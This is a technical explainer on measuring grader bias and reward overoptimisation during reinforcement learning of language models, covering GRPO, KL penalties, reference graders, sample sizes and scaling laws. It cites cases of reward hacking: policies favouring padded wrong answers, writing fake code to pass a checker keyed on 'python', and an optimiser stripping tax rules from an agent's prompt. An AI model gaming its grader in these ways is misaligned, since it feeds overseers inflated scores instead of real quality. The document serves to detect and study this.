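# Measuring grader bias during reinforcement learning optimisation

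## How a grader's errors become a training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after a model has learned to predict text, to improve how the model follows instructions, solves mathematics problems or writes code. A training run produces far too many answers for people to read, so an automatic grader scores them. The grader can be another neural network, for example, or a program that compares the final answer with an answer key. Graders make mistakes, and when a mistake raises the score of one kind of bad answer, training tends to make that kind of answer more common.

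The model under training is called the policy because mathematically it is a probability distribution over the answers to each prompt. The grader's score for an answer is the proxy reward. Measuring the grader's error requires a second, more trusted source of scores, called the reference, such as expert reviewers or a much more expensive checker. The reference must stay out of training so that the policy never adapts to it. Its scores are the reference reward. Grader bias is the average difference between the proxy and reference rewards on the answers the policy currently gives.

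### One round of training

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is the training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, and most open reasoning models now rest on a recipe that includes it, as Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, observe in their survey of 58 studies of grader errors. A round begins with a prompt, for instance an arithmetic problem. The policy samples a group of answers to that one prompt (64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*) and the grader scores each. GRPO then converts the scores into advantages:

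A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Here r_i is the score of answer i. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, and each answer's effect on the update grows with the size of its advantage.

Suppose the group has four answers. One is correct and scores 0.9. Two are plainly wrong and score 0.1 each. The last is also wrong, but it comes with a long, confident explanation, and the grader gives it 1.0. The mean is 0.525 and the standard deviation is 0.426, so the advantages are +0.88 for the correct answer, −1.00 for each plainly wrong one and +1.11 for the padded wrong one. With accurate scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct answer would have had an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. Because of the grader's error, training reinforces the padded answer more than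 any other instead of discouraging it, and reinforces the correct answer roughly half as strongly.

A grader's errors steer GRPO only when they differ between answers to the same prompt. If the grader adds 0.2 to the score of every answer, the group mean also rises by 0.2 and the advantages stay the same. If all the answers in a group get the same score, their advantages are zero and the group contributes almost nothing to the update, however many of the answers are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes this last point about reward design.

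Two brakes limit the update. Clipping removes the incentive to move an answer's probability more than a set fraction away from what it was when the policy sampled that answer. The other brake is a penalty on the policy's total distance from a frozen copy of its starting version. (Papers usually call that copy the "reference policy". It has nothing to do with the reference that checks the grader, and "starting policy" is the safer name.) With the penalty included, training maximises

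average proxy reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log[π(y|x) / π_0(y|x)]. In this expression π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π_0 is the same probability under the starting policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes β as the price of moving away from the start: a large β makes the policy stay close, and a small one permits more aggressive pursuit of the score.

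Despite this drawback, the penalty is usually kept because a reward model is most reliable on text like its training data, which resembles what the starting policy writes. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives this rationale and describes the penalty as a way to avoid high-scoring gibberish. Practice varies a good deal. *DeepSeekMath* set the coefficient at 0.04, while *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics.

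The next round starts from the updated policy, so the grader scores slightly different answers. After hundreds of rounds, the answers may be very different from those in the first round. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model is typically inaccurate on answers unlike its training data, and that the policy will learn to produce such answers.

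### What does the scoring

Four kinds of grader are in common use. A reward model is a neural network trained on human judgements, often choices between two answers, to predict which answers people would approve of. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model instructed to assess the answer. In *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), for example, a fast judge scores every answer during training, and doubtful cases go to a second judge. A rubric checker assesses the answer on separate criteria. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model scores each criterion 0 or 1, and the training reward comes from those scores. The fourth kind is an ordinary program that compares the final answer with a key, runs code against tests or checks a formal proof.

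The kinds of grader overlap. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), programs can check some of the rubric's criteria, and when they can check all of them, the method reduces to training on verifiable rewards. The distinction hardly matters for GRPO, because each kind of grader supplies one number per answer.

The kind of grader affects which errors occur. One comparison in Gupta and Joshi's survey used MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A rule-based program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. But not all programs are this strict, and unit tests often pass incorrect code because they cover too little.

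### Grader bias and the gain in reward

Write V(x, y) for the grader's score of answer y to prompt x, and R(x, y) for the reference's score on the same scale. Grader bias at checkpoint t, a saved version of the policy, is

B_t = E[V(x, y) − R(x, y)]

where the average E runs over the training prompts and over the answers that the policy gives at checkpoint t. A positive B_t means that the grader is optimistic about this policy, and a negative one that it is pessimistic. Even if nobody touches the grader, B_t can change, because the answers in the average change.

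Let V_t be the average proxy reward at checkpoint t and R_t the average reference reward. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so V_t = R_t + B_t. The same holds at the start of training, V_0 = R_0 + B_0, and subtracting one line from the other gives

V_t − V_0 = (R_t − R_0) + (B_t − B_0)

The gain in proxy reward equals the gain in reference reward plus the growth of the bias. This holds however training works, as long as the prompts and the two scoring rules stay fixed. A rising reward curve is therefore weak evidence of real improvement. A gain of 0.3 may be 0.3 of real improvement, or 0.1 of improvement and 0.2 of bias, or a real loss offset by a larger growth in bias. The training log contains only V_t, so someone has to measure the other terms separately. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s Alignment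 Project agenda, lists this as a research problem, calling for metrics and probes that reveal when a reward model's judgements disagree with held-out evaluations.

### Bias is not noise

A judge that scores the same answer 0.6 on one call and 0.8 on the next is noisy. If its scores for each answer average to the reference's score, the noise adds nothing to B_t. It makes individual updates less accurate but doesn't push the policy in any consistent direction.

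Random mistakes in pass-or-fail grading are a little less simple, because they do shift the average. Suppose the grader passes any wrong answer with probability a and fails any correct answer with probability b, whatever the answer looks like. If the policy is right with probability p, then

V_t = a + (1 − a − b) × p, and B_t = a − (a + b) × p

Gupta and Joshi use the expression for V_t to explain why such errors mostly slow learning. When GRPO subtracts the group mean, the constant a drops out, leaving the true signal shrunk by the factor 1 − a − b. Dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor. As long as 1 − a − b is positive, the proxy reward and the reference reward rise and fall together.

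Even when a grader's errors are random, its bias still changes as the policy improves. If the errors of the language-model judge with a = 0.336 and b = 0.162 were random, its bias would be about +0.09 for a policy that is right half the time and about −0.11 once the policy is right 90% of the time. The judge would go from overestimating the reward to underestimating it only because the policy improved, so a change in bias is not in itself a sign that the policy is exploiting the grader. Growing bias is a concern when the reference reward is flat or falling.

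That combination needs errors that depend on the content of the answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors. Their task was adding and subtracting long decimal numbers, where a program can compute the true answer, and they compared a clean checker with faulty versions of it. Randomly flipping a moderate share of the checker's verdicts delayed learning but left final performance much the same. By contrast, a checker that accepted near misses was passing almost every wrong answer the policy gave by about step 50, so nearly all scores were equal and learning stalled. Another checker passed any output that contained the word "python". The policy began to write imitation code with an invented result at the end, and its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with the clean checker.

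Random errors can also do more harm than the formula predicts. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a Qwen model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions still climbed from about 5% to 72% on MATH-500, only four points below the run without flips. But a Llama model in the same study collapsed with 30% flipped, although the formula predicts only slower learning at that rate.

### A worked example

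Content-dependent bias can be invisible at the start, and an invented case with three types of answer is enough to see why.

- Correct answers have R = 1 and V = 0.9, and make up 0.60 of what the starting policy writes.
- Plain wrong answers have R = 0 and V = 0.1, with a share of 0.38.
- Padded wrong answers have R = 0 and V = 1.0, with a share of 0.02.

The grader scores correct answers 0.1 too low, which contributes −0.060 to the bias. It scores plain wrong answers 0.1 too high, which contributes +0.038. Its error on padded answers is ten times as large, but those answers are so rare that they contribute only +0.020. The sum is −0.002, so the grader looks almost perfect on average.

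To see where training leads, take the policy that does best under the objective with the KL penalty. It has a known form, in which each answer's share is proportional to

starting share × exp(V / β)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes this as a Bayesian update, with the starting policy as the prior and the score as the evidence. For any two answers, the ratio of their shares is the starting ratio multiplied by exp((difference in V) / β). *GARDO* (2025) uses the same form to analyse reward hacking in diffusion models. Padded answers start at one for every 30 correct ones and score 0.1 higher. At β = 0.05 the multiplier is e² ≈ 7.4, so padded answers remain a minority. At β = 0.02 it is e⁵ ≈ 148, and there are about five padded answers for every correct one.

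The table below gives the full results, with the bias calculated before rounding. The last column shows the KL divergence from the starting policy. Researchers fit curves of both rewards against this divergence.

| β | Correct | Plain wrong | Padded wrong | Proxy reward | Reference reward | Bias | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.380 | 0.020 | 0.598 | 0.600 | −0.002 | 0 |
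| 0.18 | 0.938 | 0.007 | 0.055 | 0.900 | 0.938 | −0.039 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.917 | 0.000 | 0.083 | 0.908 | 0.917 | −0.009 | 0.51 |
| 0.05 | 0.802 | 0.000 | 0.198 | 0.920 | 0.802 | +0.117 | 0.69 |
| 0.02 | 0.168 | 0.000 | 0.832 | 0.983 | 0.168 | +0.815 | 2.89 |

The grader scores correct answers far above plain wrong ones, so training at first nearly eliminates plain wrong answers and raises the reference reward to about 0.94. Almost all the remaining answers are either correct or padded, and the grader scores the padded ones higher. As training continues, the proxy reward rises to 0.983 while the reference reward drops to 0.168. Researchers call this stage overoptimisation.

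The size of the bias before training did not predict any of this, and its size during training can also mislead. At β = 0.10 the bias is −0.009, which would look like excellent agreement, but the reference reward is already past its peak. Between β = 0.18 and β = 0.10, the bias rose by 0.030, more than the proxy reward did, so by the decomposition the reference reward must have fallen.

A cautious β gives less protection than the table suggests, because developers sometimes reset the anchor by replacing the frozen starting policy with the current one and training again. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k such rounds at a given β have the same optimum as a single round at β/k, so five rounds at 0.10 have the same optimum as one round at 0.02, the table's bottom row. In that paper's experiments, however, resets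 gave a clearly higher true reward than a lower β did, which the formula cannot explain.

Real training also departs from the formula in other ways. The formula implies that two answers with equal scores keep the same odds relative to each other throughout training. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested this with a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, using a checker that accepted the right answer and exactly one wrong answer to each. Wrong answers started at about 13% of the accepted ones, and by the formula they should have stayed there. When the checker's mistake differed from problem to problem, their share fell to 2.5%. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, their share ended at 16% on average, though the ten runs varied so widely that the rise is within the margin of error. The results differ because all prompts share one set of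 parameters, so an update on one problem also affects the others. The three-answer example treats each answer type in isolation, so it should not be used to forecast any actual run.

### Two kinds of individual decision

B_t is a single number for a whole checkpoint, so it can show that the grader and the reference have diverged but not which individual decisions are responsible. A developer needs that information to fix the problem. "Individual decision" has two meanings here.

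A verdict is a decision by the grader. In a rubric, it might be the ruling that an answer meets the criterion "explains the reasoning thoroughly". If padded answers score highly because of that ruling, the developer can rewrite the criterion or replace the judge. A step is a decision by the policy within an answer, such as a line of reasoning or a tool call. In a padded answer, it might be the point where the policy stops calculating and starts adding filler.

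Verdicts are easier to isolate than the steps of an answer, because a rubric checker can record each verdict. When GRPO uses one score for the whole answer, it gives every token (a word or fragment of a word) the same advantage, so the filler gets as much credit as any sound arithmetic before it. *DeepSeekMath* also tests a version that scores each step separately with a process reward model. This kind of grader can help locate the step where bias enters, but it has biases of its own.

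## Choosing a reference and estimating bias from a sample

A useful reference for estimating grader bias is more accurate than the grader and makes mistakes on different answers. If the grader and the reference both overrate padded answers by 0.5, the difference between their scores, V − R, is zero for those answers, and the estimate misses the bias they share.

### Six kinds of reference

| Reference | Cost | Its own errors | Errors it may share with the grader |
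|---|---|---|---|
| Larger "gold" reward model | One training run, then very little per answer | Poor accuracy on answers unlike its training data | Mistakes in the human choices, if both models learned from the same ones |
| Panel of stronger judges | Often less than a cent per answer and judge | Leniency, credit for length and polish | Habits common to language models, especially if a panel member's verdicts trained the grader |
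| Answer key | The work of writing it | Wrong or incomplete entries | Every error in the key, if the grader uses the same key |
| Exactly computable rule | Programming time | None in what it computes, which may differ from what matters | The same mismatch, if the grader imitates the rule |
| Human raters | Several dollars per answer | Inconsistency, missed mistakes | Misjudgements that the grader learned from human ratings |
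| External benchmark | Little | Different prompts, so no value of V − R | Few, unless the same judge scores it |

Human raters are the usual standard, but they are expensive. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo et al., 2026) trained models to write how-to instructions, such as the legal steps for selling a share of an apartment. Raters looked for any failure that would stop a reader from reaching the goal. Three people labelled 200 answers for about $3,600, or $18 per answer, whereas GPT 5 judges 7,000 answers for about $15. In the pilot rounds, many raters marked every departure from the example solution as a failure, or missed indisputable failures because the text read smoothly. Their agreement was 0.273 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Better training and a qualification test raised it to 0.593.

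Language-model judges also miss failures in text that reads well. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a judge that gave a software service 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, although a memory leak would crash the service under load. A human expert gave it 1. A hurried rater might also have given it 4, and V − R would then have been zero.

Adding judges doesn't reliably make grades more accurate. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three judges on 80 chatbot conversations with six criteria each. Gemini-3-Flash matched 60.4% of the labels, GPT-5.4-nano 51.0% and LLaMA-3.1-8B 19.4%. A majority vote of the three matched 57.1%, less than Gemini-3-Flash alone, although its overall scores were slightly closer to the labels. A language model wrote those labels, so they may contain errors too. Asking Gemini-3-Flash several times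 and taking the majority added at most 1.1 percentage points, since a model mostly makes the same systematic errors on each call. A panel therefore needs members that are individually accurate and come from different model families.

An error in an answer key can do lasting damage, even though keys look safer than judges. One of Wahi's systems used an automated optimiser to rewrite the instructions of a contract-review agent. The program that loaded the key marked a contract as compliant whenever a certain piece of text was missing from its records, including one contract that lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent lost credit for correctly reporting the missing clauses, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. A reference that used the same key would have shared the error and shown no bias.

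An exact rule avoids such errors when it directly computes what we want to know, such as Egashira and colleagues' decimal sums or whether an access policy permits an action. Other rules only approximate it. Wahi's program passed a quotation from a contract if it shared at least half its words with the answer key's quotation, so it failed correct answers that left out boilerplate.

A gold reward model takes little enough compute to score every answer at every checkpoint, so it is attractive for laboratory studies of overoptimisation. Researchers in these studies treat the gold score as the truth. Their results therefore describe how far the policy has moved from what the gold model scores highly, and they need a separate argument to relate this to human judgement.

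Chang and colleagues tested their three trained models on 12 benchmarks outside the how-to task, and the average changes were +0.52, +0.06 and +1.05 points. This is good evidence against broad damage, but it doesn't show whether the judge overrates the new how-to instructions, because the benchmarks don't score them.

### Re-scoring the same answers

Chang and colleagues also checked directly, using two other judges. They trained a model for 1,000 steps of GRPO with How2Judge, an 8-billion-parameter judge that had learned from GPT 5's verdicts, then had GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the same answers that How2Judge had scored. The table shows each judge's gain in the percentage of answers without a critical failure. The last two columns subtract each of the other judges' gains from How2Judge's. By the decomposition of reward, this difference is the growth in bias.

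| Policy | Gain, How2Judge | Gain, GPT 5 | Gain, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Bias growth against GPT 5 | Bias growth against Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.23 | 9.15 | 9.17 | 4.08 | 4.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.10 | 8.76 | 8.03 | 1.34 | 2.07 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 10.58 | 11.09 | 6.77 | −0.51 | 3.81 |

Most of the improvement remains when measured by either outside judge, GPT 5 or Gemini. For Qwen3-4B, growth in bias accounts for a little under a third of the gain with either judge as the reference. The choice of reference matters much more for Olmo-3-7B, where bias doesn't grow relative to GPT 5, but its growth relative to Gemini accounts for more than a third of the gain. How2Judge agreed with GPT 5 on 90.5% of a human-labelled test set, but the two probably share errors because one learned from the other, so Gemini is the more independent check.

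But a smaller gain under a second judge doesn't prove that the policy exploited the first, because random errors in the second judge would also shrink the gain, by the same factor 1 − a − b as in training. Gemini was already much stricter before training, when it passed 15.66% of Qwen3-4B's answers and How2Judge passed 30.29%. If Gemini rejects some good answers at random, part of the apparent growth in bias comes from Gemini's own error. Human labels on a sample of the answers where the two judges disagree would help separate these explanations.

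Rao and Callison-Burch attempted a similar check, but their design can't isolate the effect of the judge. They trained a Qwen3-4B model to follow complex instructions, with Gemini-3-Flash as the judge. The average score on 81 validation prompts rose by 0.039, from 0.756 to 0.795. The gain was only 0.023 under GPT-5.4-mini (p = 0.243, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time if training had changed nothing). However, the starting and trained models both wrote new answers for the second judge, so the 0.016 drop in the gain could come from the change of judge or the change of answers, as Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge. Their published effect sizes also imply a standard error of roughly 0.026 for the drop, so it could easily be chance.

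The rule is that both graders must score the same answers. This removes the sampling of answers as a rival explanation, and it also makes the estimate more precise, because

Var(V − R) = Var(V) + Var(R) − 2 Cov(V, R)

When the two graders score separate samples, the covariance term drops out of the variance of the estimated bias. Suppose V and R have standard deviations of 0.45 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.65. If both graders score the same answers, V − R has a standard deviation of 0.4. With separate samples of equal size, the effective standard deviation is 0.67, so the same precision takes nearly three times as many labels.

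### How many labels it takes

To estimate B_t, a developer draws n answers at random from those the policy gives at checkpoint t, has the reference score them, and averages the differences:

estimated B_t = (1/n) × Σ (V_i − R_i), with standard error s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the n differences, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For pass-or-fail scores, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a variance formula which implies that s² is the rate of disagreement minus the square of the bias. If a grader and a reference disagree on 16% of answers, equally often in each direction, the bias is zero and s is 0.4. This value is realistic, since How2Judge disagreed with the human majority on 19.5% of answers, which gives an s of about 0.44.

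Detecting a change between two checkpoints takes more labels than estimating the bias at one, because both estimates are uncertain. For two independent samples, the number of labels per checkpoint is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

where δ is the rise in bias to detect. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size. With s = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, n is 2 × 7.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 1,000. At the prices Chang and colleagues paid, that is $18,000 per checkpoint for three human raters per answer, or about $2 for GPT 5. Halving δ quadruples the number. A developer who compares ten checkpoints with the start, and wants a 5% false-alarm rate across all ten comparisons, needs about 1,700.

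Using the same prompts at both checkpoints can reduce these numbers. If the values of V − R at the two checkpoints have correlation ρ across prompts, the required numbers are multiplied by 1 − ρ.

The formulas assume that the labelled answers are independent. Answers in one GRPO group share a prompt, so 1,000 answers from 16 prompts carry much less information than one answer to each of 1,000 prompts. Several verdicts on one answer are not independent either. Rao and Callison-Burch chose not to run an ordinary significance test on 819 grading decisions because several of the decisions concerned the same student's response.

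If How2Judge and GPT 5 disagree on about 9.5% of answers to the how-to test's 7,000 prompts, the standard error of the growth in bias is about half a percentage point. Olmo-3-7B's growth of −0.51 points is therefore indistinguishable from zero, while Qwen3-4B's growth of 4.08 points is far too large to be chance.

### Combining a few labels with many grader scores

The reference can label only a few answers, but the grader scores every answer during training. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the two. Applied to training, their estimate of the average reference reward is

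estimated R_t = (average V over N unlabelled answers) − (average of V − R over n labelled answers)

They call the subtracted term the rectifier, and it is the same quantity as the estimate of grader bias. The 95% interval is

± 1.96 × √(s²_(V−R) / n + s²_V / N)

where s²_(V−R) and s²_V are the variances of V − R and V. Since N is large, the first term dominates, and the method beats using the labels alone when V − R varies less than R does. Take the standard deviations above, with 500 labelled answers and 50,000 unlabelled ones. The interval is ±0.035, compared with ±0.044 from the labels alone, which would need about 770 labels to match it.

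The advantage depends on the grader still being informative. If the correlation between V and R falls from 0.65 to 0.2 as training proceeds, the interval widens to ±0.053, worse than ignoring the grader. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem with an adjustable weight λ, for which *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) gives the formula:

estimated R_t = λ × (average V over unlabelled answers) + (average of R − λV over labelled answers)

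With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the labels, and with λ = 1 it is the original method. Any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate, however biased the grader is. In the example, the best λ falls from about 0.7 to 0.2, and the interval returns to ±0.043. Using the grader's scores then barely reduces the number of labels needed. This is awkward for monitoring, because overoptimisation weakens the correlation when precise estimates matter most.

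The estimate depends on two conditions that are easy to violate during training. The labelled and unlabelled answers must come from the same distribution, so labels on the starting policy's answers can't correct the scores of a later checkpoint. The grader must also be independent of the labelled data. A developer who retrains the grader on those answers has to collect new labelled answers for the next estimate.

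Rubrics add another difficulty because people may label single criteria, while the reward applies to the whole answer. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) solves a similar problem for search engines, where people label individual documents but the metric applies to a query's results as a whole.

### Relating bias to properties of the answer

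An average difference doesn't show which answers the grader overrates. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose a regression that can. Their model treats each score as a coarse reading of an underlying continuous value φ, and explains φ by who graded the answer and what the answer was like. To compare graders on different language models, they include an interaction between grader and model. A developer can put checkpoints in the place of the models:

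φ = β₀ + β₁G + β₂C + β₃(G × C) + β₄L + β₅(G × L)

G is +1 when the grader gave the score and −1 when the reference did. C is 0 for the starting policy and 1 for the later checkpoint, and L is the length of the answer. The difference between grader and reference is then 2(β₁ + β₃C + β₅L). If β₁ is the only non-zero term in that difference, the grader is uniformly lenient or harsh, which GRPO largely cancels. A positive β₅ is more worrying because it means the grader gives more credit for length than the reference does, and answers to the same prompt differ in length. β₃ measures the growth in bias that length doesn't explain.

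Estimating the interaction with length requires scores from both graders. Chang and colleagues fitted a regression to How2Judge's verdicts alone, and found that each extra percentage point of length, relative to the example solution, went with 1.5% higher odds of passing. They interpret this as a bias towards long answers, but it could partly reflect longer answers being more complete, and separating the two explanations would require a reference. Training did lengthen answers when there was no reward for staying close to the example's length. Qwen3-8B's answers were then 53% longer than the examples, and it scored 67.00 instead of 48.62.

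Dubois and colleagues use Bayesian estimation, which gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient and can account for repeated prompts or raters. Their worked examples demonstrate the method on simulated data rather than scores from real graders. The coefficients are on the scale of φ, so a β₃ of 0.1 does not mean that bias rises by 0.1 or 0.2. To find the change in bias, the developer has to simulate scores from the fitted model.

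### How tuning uses up a reference

When a developer uses a reference to choose between judges, prompts or checkpoints, the choice favours those the reference happens to overrate. The effect can be large even when nobody intends it. Rao and Callison-Burch reported the best of ten checkpoints, chosen using the same 81 prompts used to measure its gain of 0.039, which has a standard error of about 0.017. If all ten checkpoints were no better than the starting policy and their errors were independent, the best would still appear about 0.026 better. The real inflation is probably smaller because the checkpoints share prompts and a baseline, but it may explain some of the drop under the second judge.

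Wahi describes a judge that rated software repositories from 1 to 5, while an optimiser repeatedly rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to reference labels. Over six rounds, exact agreement on 54 repositories began at 46.3%, stayed between 42.6% and 46.3% for the next four rounds, and reached 51.9% in the last, when the judge had to write its reasons before its score. Agreement was 80% on the small subset that guided the tuning, so using only that subset would have greatly overestimated the judge's agreement with the reference labels. (Wahi gives the size of this subset as 15 repositories in one place and 10 in another.)

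Wahi attributes the gap to overfitting, but the labels may also have contributed. Senior engineers labelled only 15 of the 54 repositories, and a model tuned to match their labels labelled the other 39. If those 15 were the tuning subset, the judge matched the labels on 12 of the 15 (80%) and 16 of the 39 (41%). Both the repositories and the source of the labels differ between these two figures, so the comparison has the same weakness as one with regenerated answers. The improvement in the last round also amounts to only five repositories.

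Wahi's remedy is to split the cases once, before tuning, and keep the held-out part away from every component that proposes changes. After each round, the system reveals only the held-out pass rate, not which cases failed. On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim of generalisation, but 10.5 points is just two of the 19 cases. Even the pass rate leaks information if the developer selects on it many times. It is safest to keep another labelled set and use it only once, after all the choices are final.

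### When human judgement is the problem

All these methods measure the distance to the reference. If T is the true quality of an answer, then

V − T = (V − R) + (R − T)

and labels from the reference inform only the first term. Suppose human raters overrate a certain kind of argument by 0.3, and a reward model has learned the same habit from them. V − R is zero, the grader's true bias is 0.3, and a larger sample only makes the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

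*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that this situation is common in AI safety research. It focuses on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model reveals about a much more capable one. Another is combining ten studies into one estimate of risk when all ten may rest on the same mistaken assumption.

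Training can make the second term worse. When human approval is the reward, the errors that remain in the policy's work tend to be the ones reviewers don't notice. Replacing the reviewers with another AI system may not help, because systems that share weights, training data or a reward model can make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues support these claims mainly by argument and don't measure R − T on real research tasks.

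They do propose ways to study it where the truth is available. On tasks that are easy for experts to judge but hard for everyone else, non-experts can serve as the reference, R, while experts supply the truth, T. Finished research projects can also be used if their results appeared after the model's training cutoff. These tests measure R − T directly, but only on tasks that someone can already check. Extending the results to other tasks requires a theory of how errors carry over from one kind of task to another, which Bowkis and colleagues list as an open problem.

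## The gap between grader and reference as training proceeds

An estimate of grader bias applies to a single checkpoint. To find out when training stopped helping, a developer needs to score the policy repeatedly during the run with both the grader and the reference. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the standard experiment of this kind, with a gold reward model as the reference.

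### The gold-model experiment

Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They set aside 10% of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train the graders, which were proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against one proxy at a time, and scored the results at each stage with the gold model.

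They optimised in two ways, with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers to a prompt and only the one with the highest proxy score is kept. This doesn't change the policy's parameters, but it does change the distribution of answers, whose KL divergence from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty.

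Every model's scores were shifted before the curves were compared, so that the starting policy averaged zero. This removes the initial bias B_0, so the distance between the proxy and gold curves is the growth in bias. The gold scores were also scaled to a variance of one.

### Where the gold reward peaks

In both cases the gold reward rose, peaked and fell while the proxy reward kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

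best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β come from fitting the curve, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces it.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), and putting that back into the formula gives a height of α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is its location.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero at

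d = exp(α/β − 1)

where the gold reward is βd. Take α = 0.8 and β = 0.25, which are invented values. Then d = exp(2.2) ≈ 9.0, and the peak is at about 81 nats. The table follows the curve on either side.

| KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.0 | 1.58 |
| 41 | 6.4 | 2.15 |
| 81 | 9.0 | 2.26 |
| 195 | 14.0 | 1.97 |
| 602 | 24.5 | 0.00 |

At 602 nats the policy is no better than when it started. The peak's location is very sensitive to the constants, because α/β sits in an exponent. If β were 0.28 the peak would be at 41 nats, and if it were 0.22, at 195. But the curve is flat near the top, so with the true β at 0.25, stopping at 41 nats loses about 5% of the achievable gain, and stopping at 195 loses about 13%.

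The best-of-n formula has better evidence than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. They chose the reinforcement learning formula by trying several, and it can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, so the fits predict where the reference reward will peak but not how large the bias will be at that point.

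A peak also rules out the simplest explanation of the gap. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with the noise averaging zero. Among answers with proxy score v, the average gold score is then

μ + (v − μ) × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

where μ is the overall average. The fraction is less than one, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward, but it never falls. A fall needs errors that are larger on the answers the policy moves towards, as with the padded answers in the earlier example.

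### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the proxy's size, but β fell steadily, which by the formula makes the gold score peak later and higher. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, though the trend was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference.

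Policy size affected overoptimisation less than one might expect. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion one and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, so this is thin evidence that a more capable policy won't exploit a grader sooner.

Gao and colleagues' result on the KL penalty is their most awkward for common practice. With a penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at any given KL, but its gold reward at that KL was no better. The penalty only kept the policy closer to its starting point, which a developer could also do by ending the run early. They warn that the result may depend on their training settings. However, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), using newer models and GRPO, also found that a penalty didn't prevent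 overoptimisation, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

Fresh labels should help more. Suppose a developer divides the distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new proxy on new labels before each round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the formula gives k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), which is βd log k more than a single round gives. With the invented constants, four rounds would add about 3.1 to a peak of 2.26. Gao and colleagues derived this gain but did not test it, and the result cannot hold when the rounds become very short.

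### Training on preferences without a reward model

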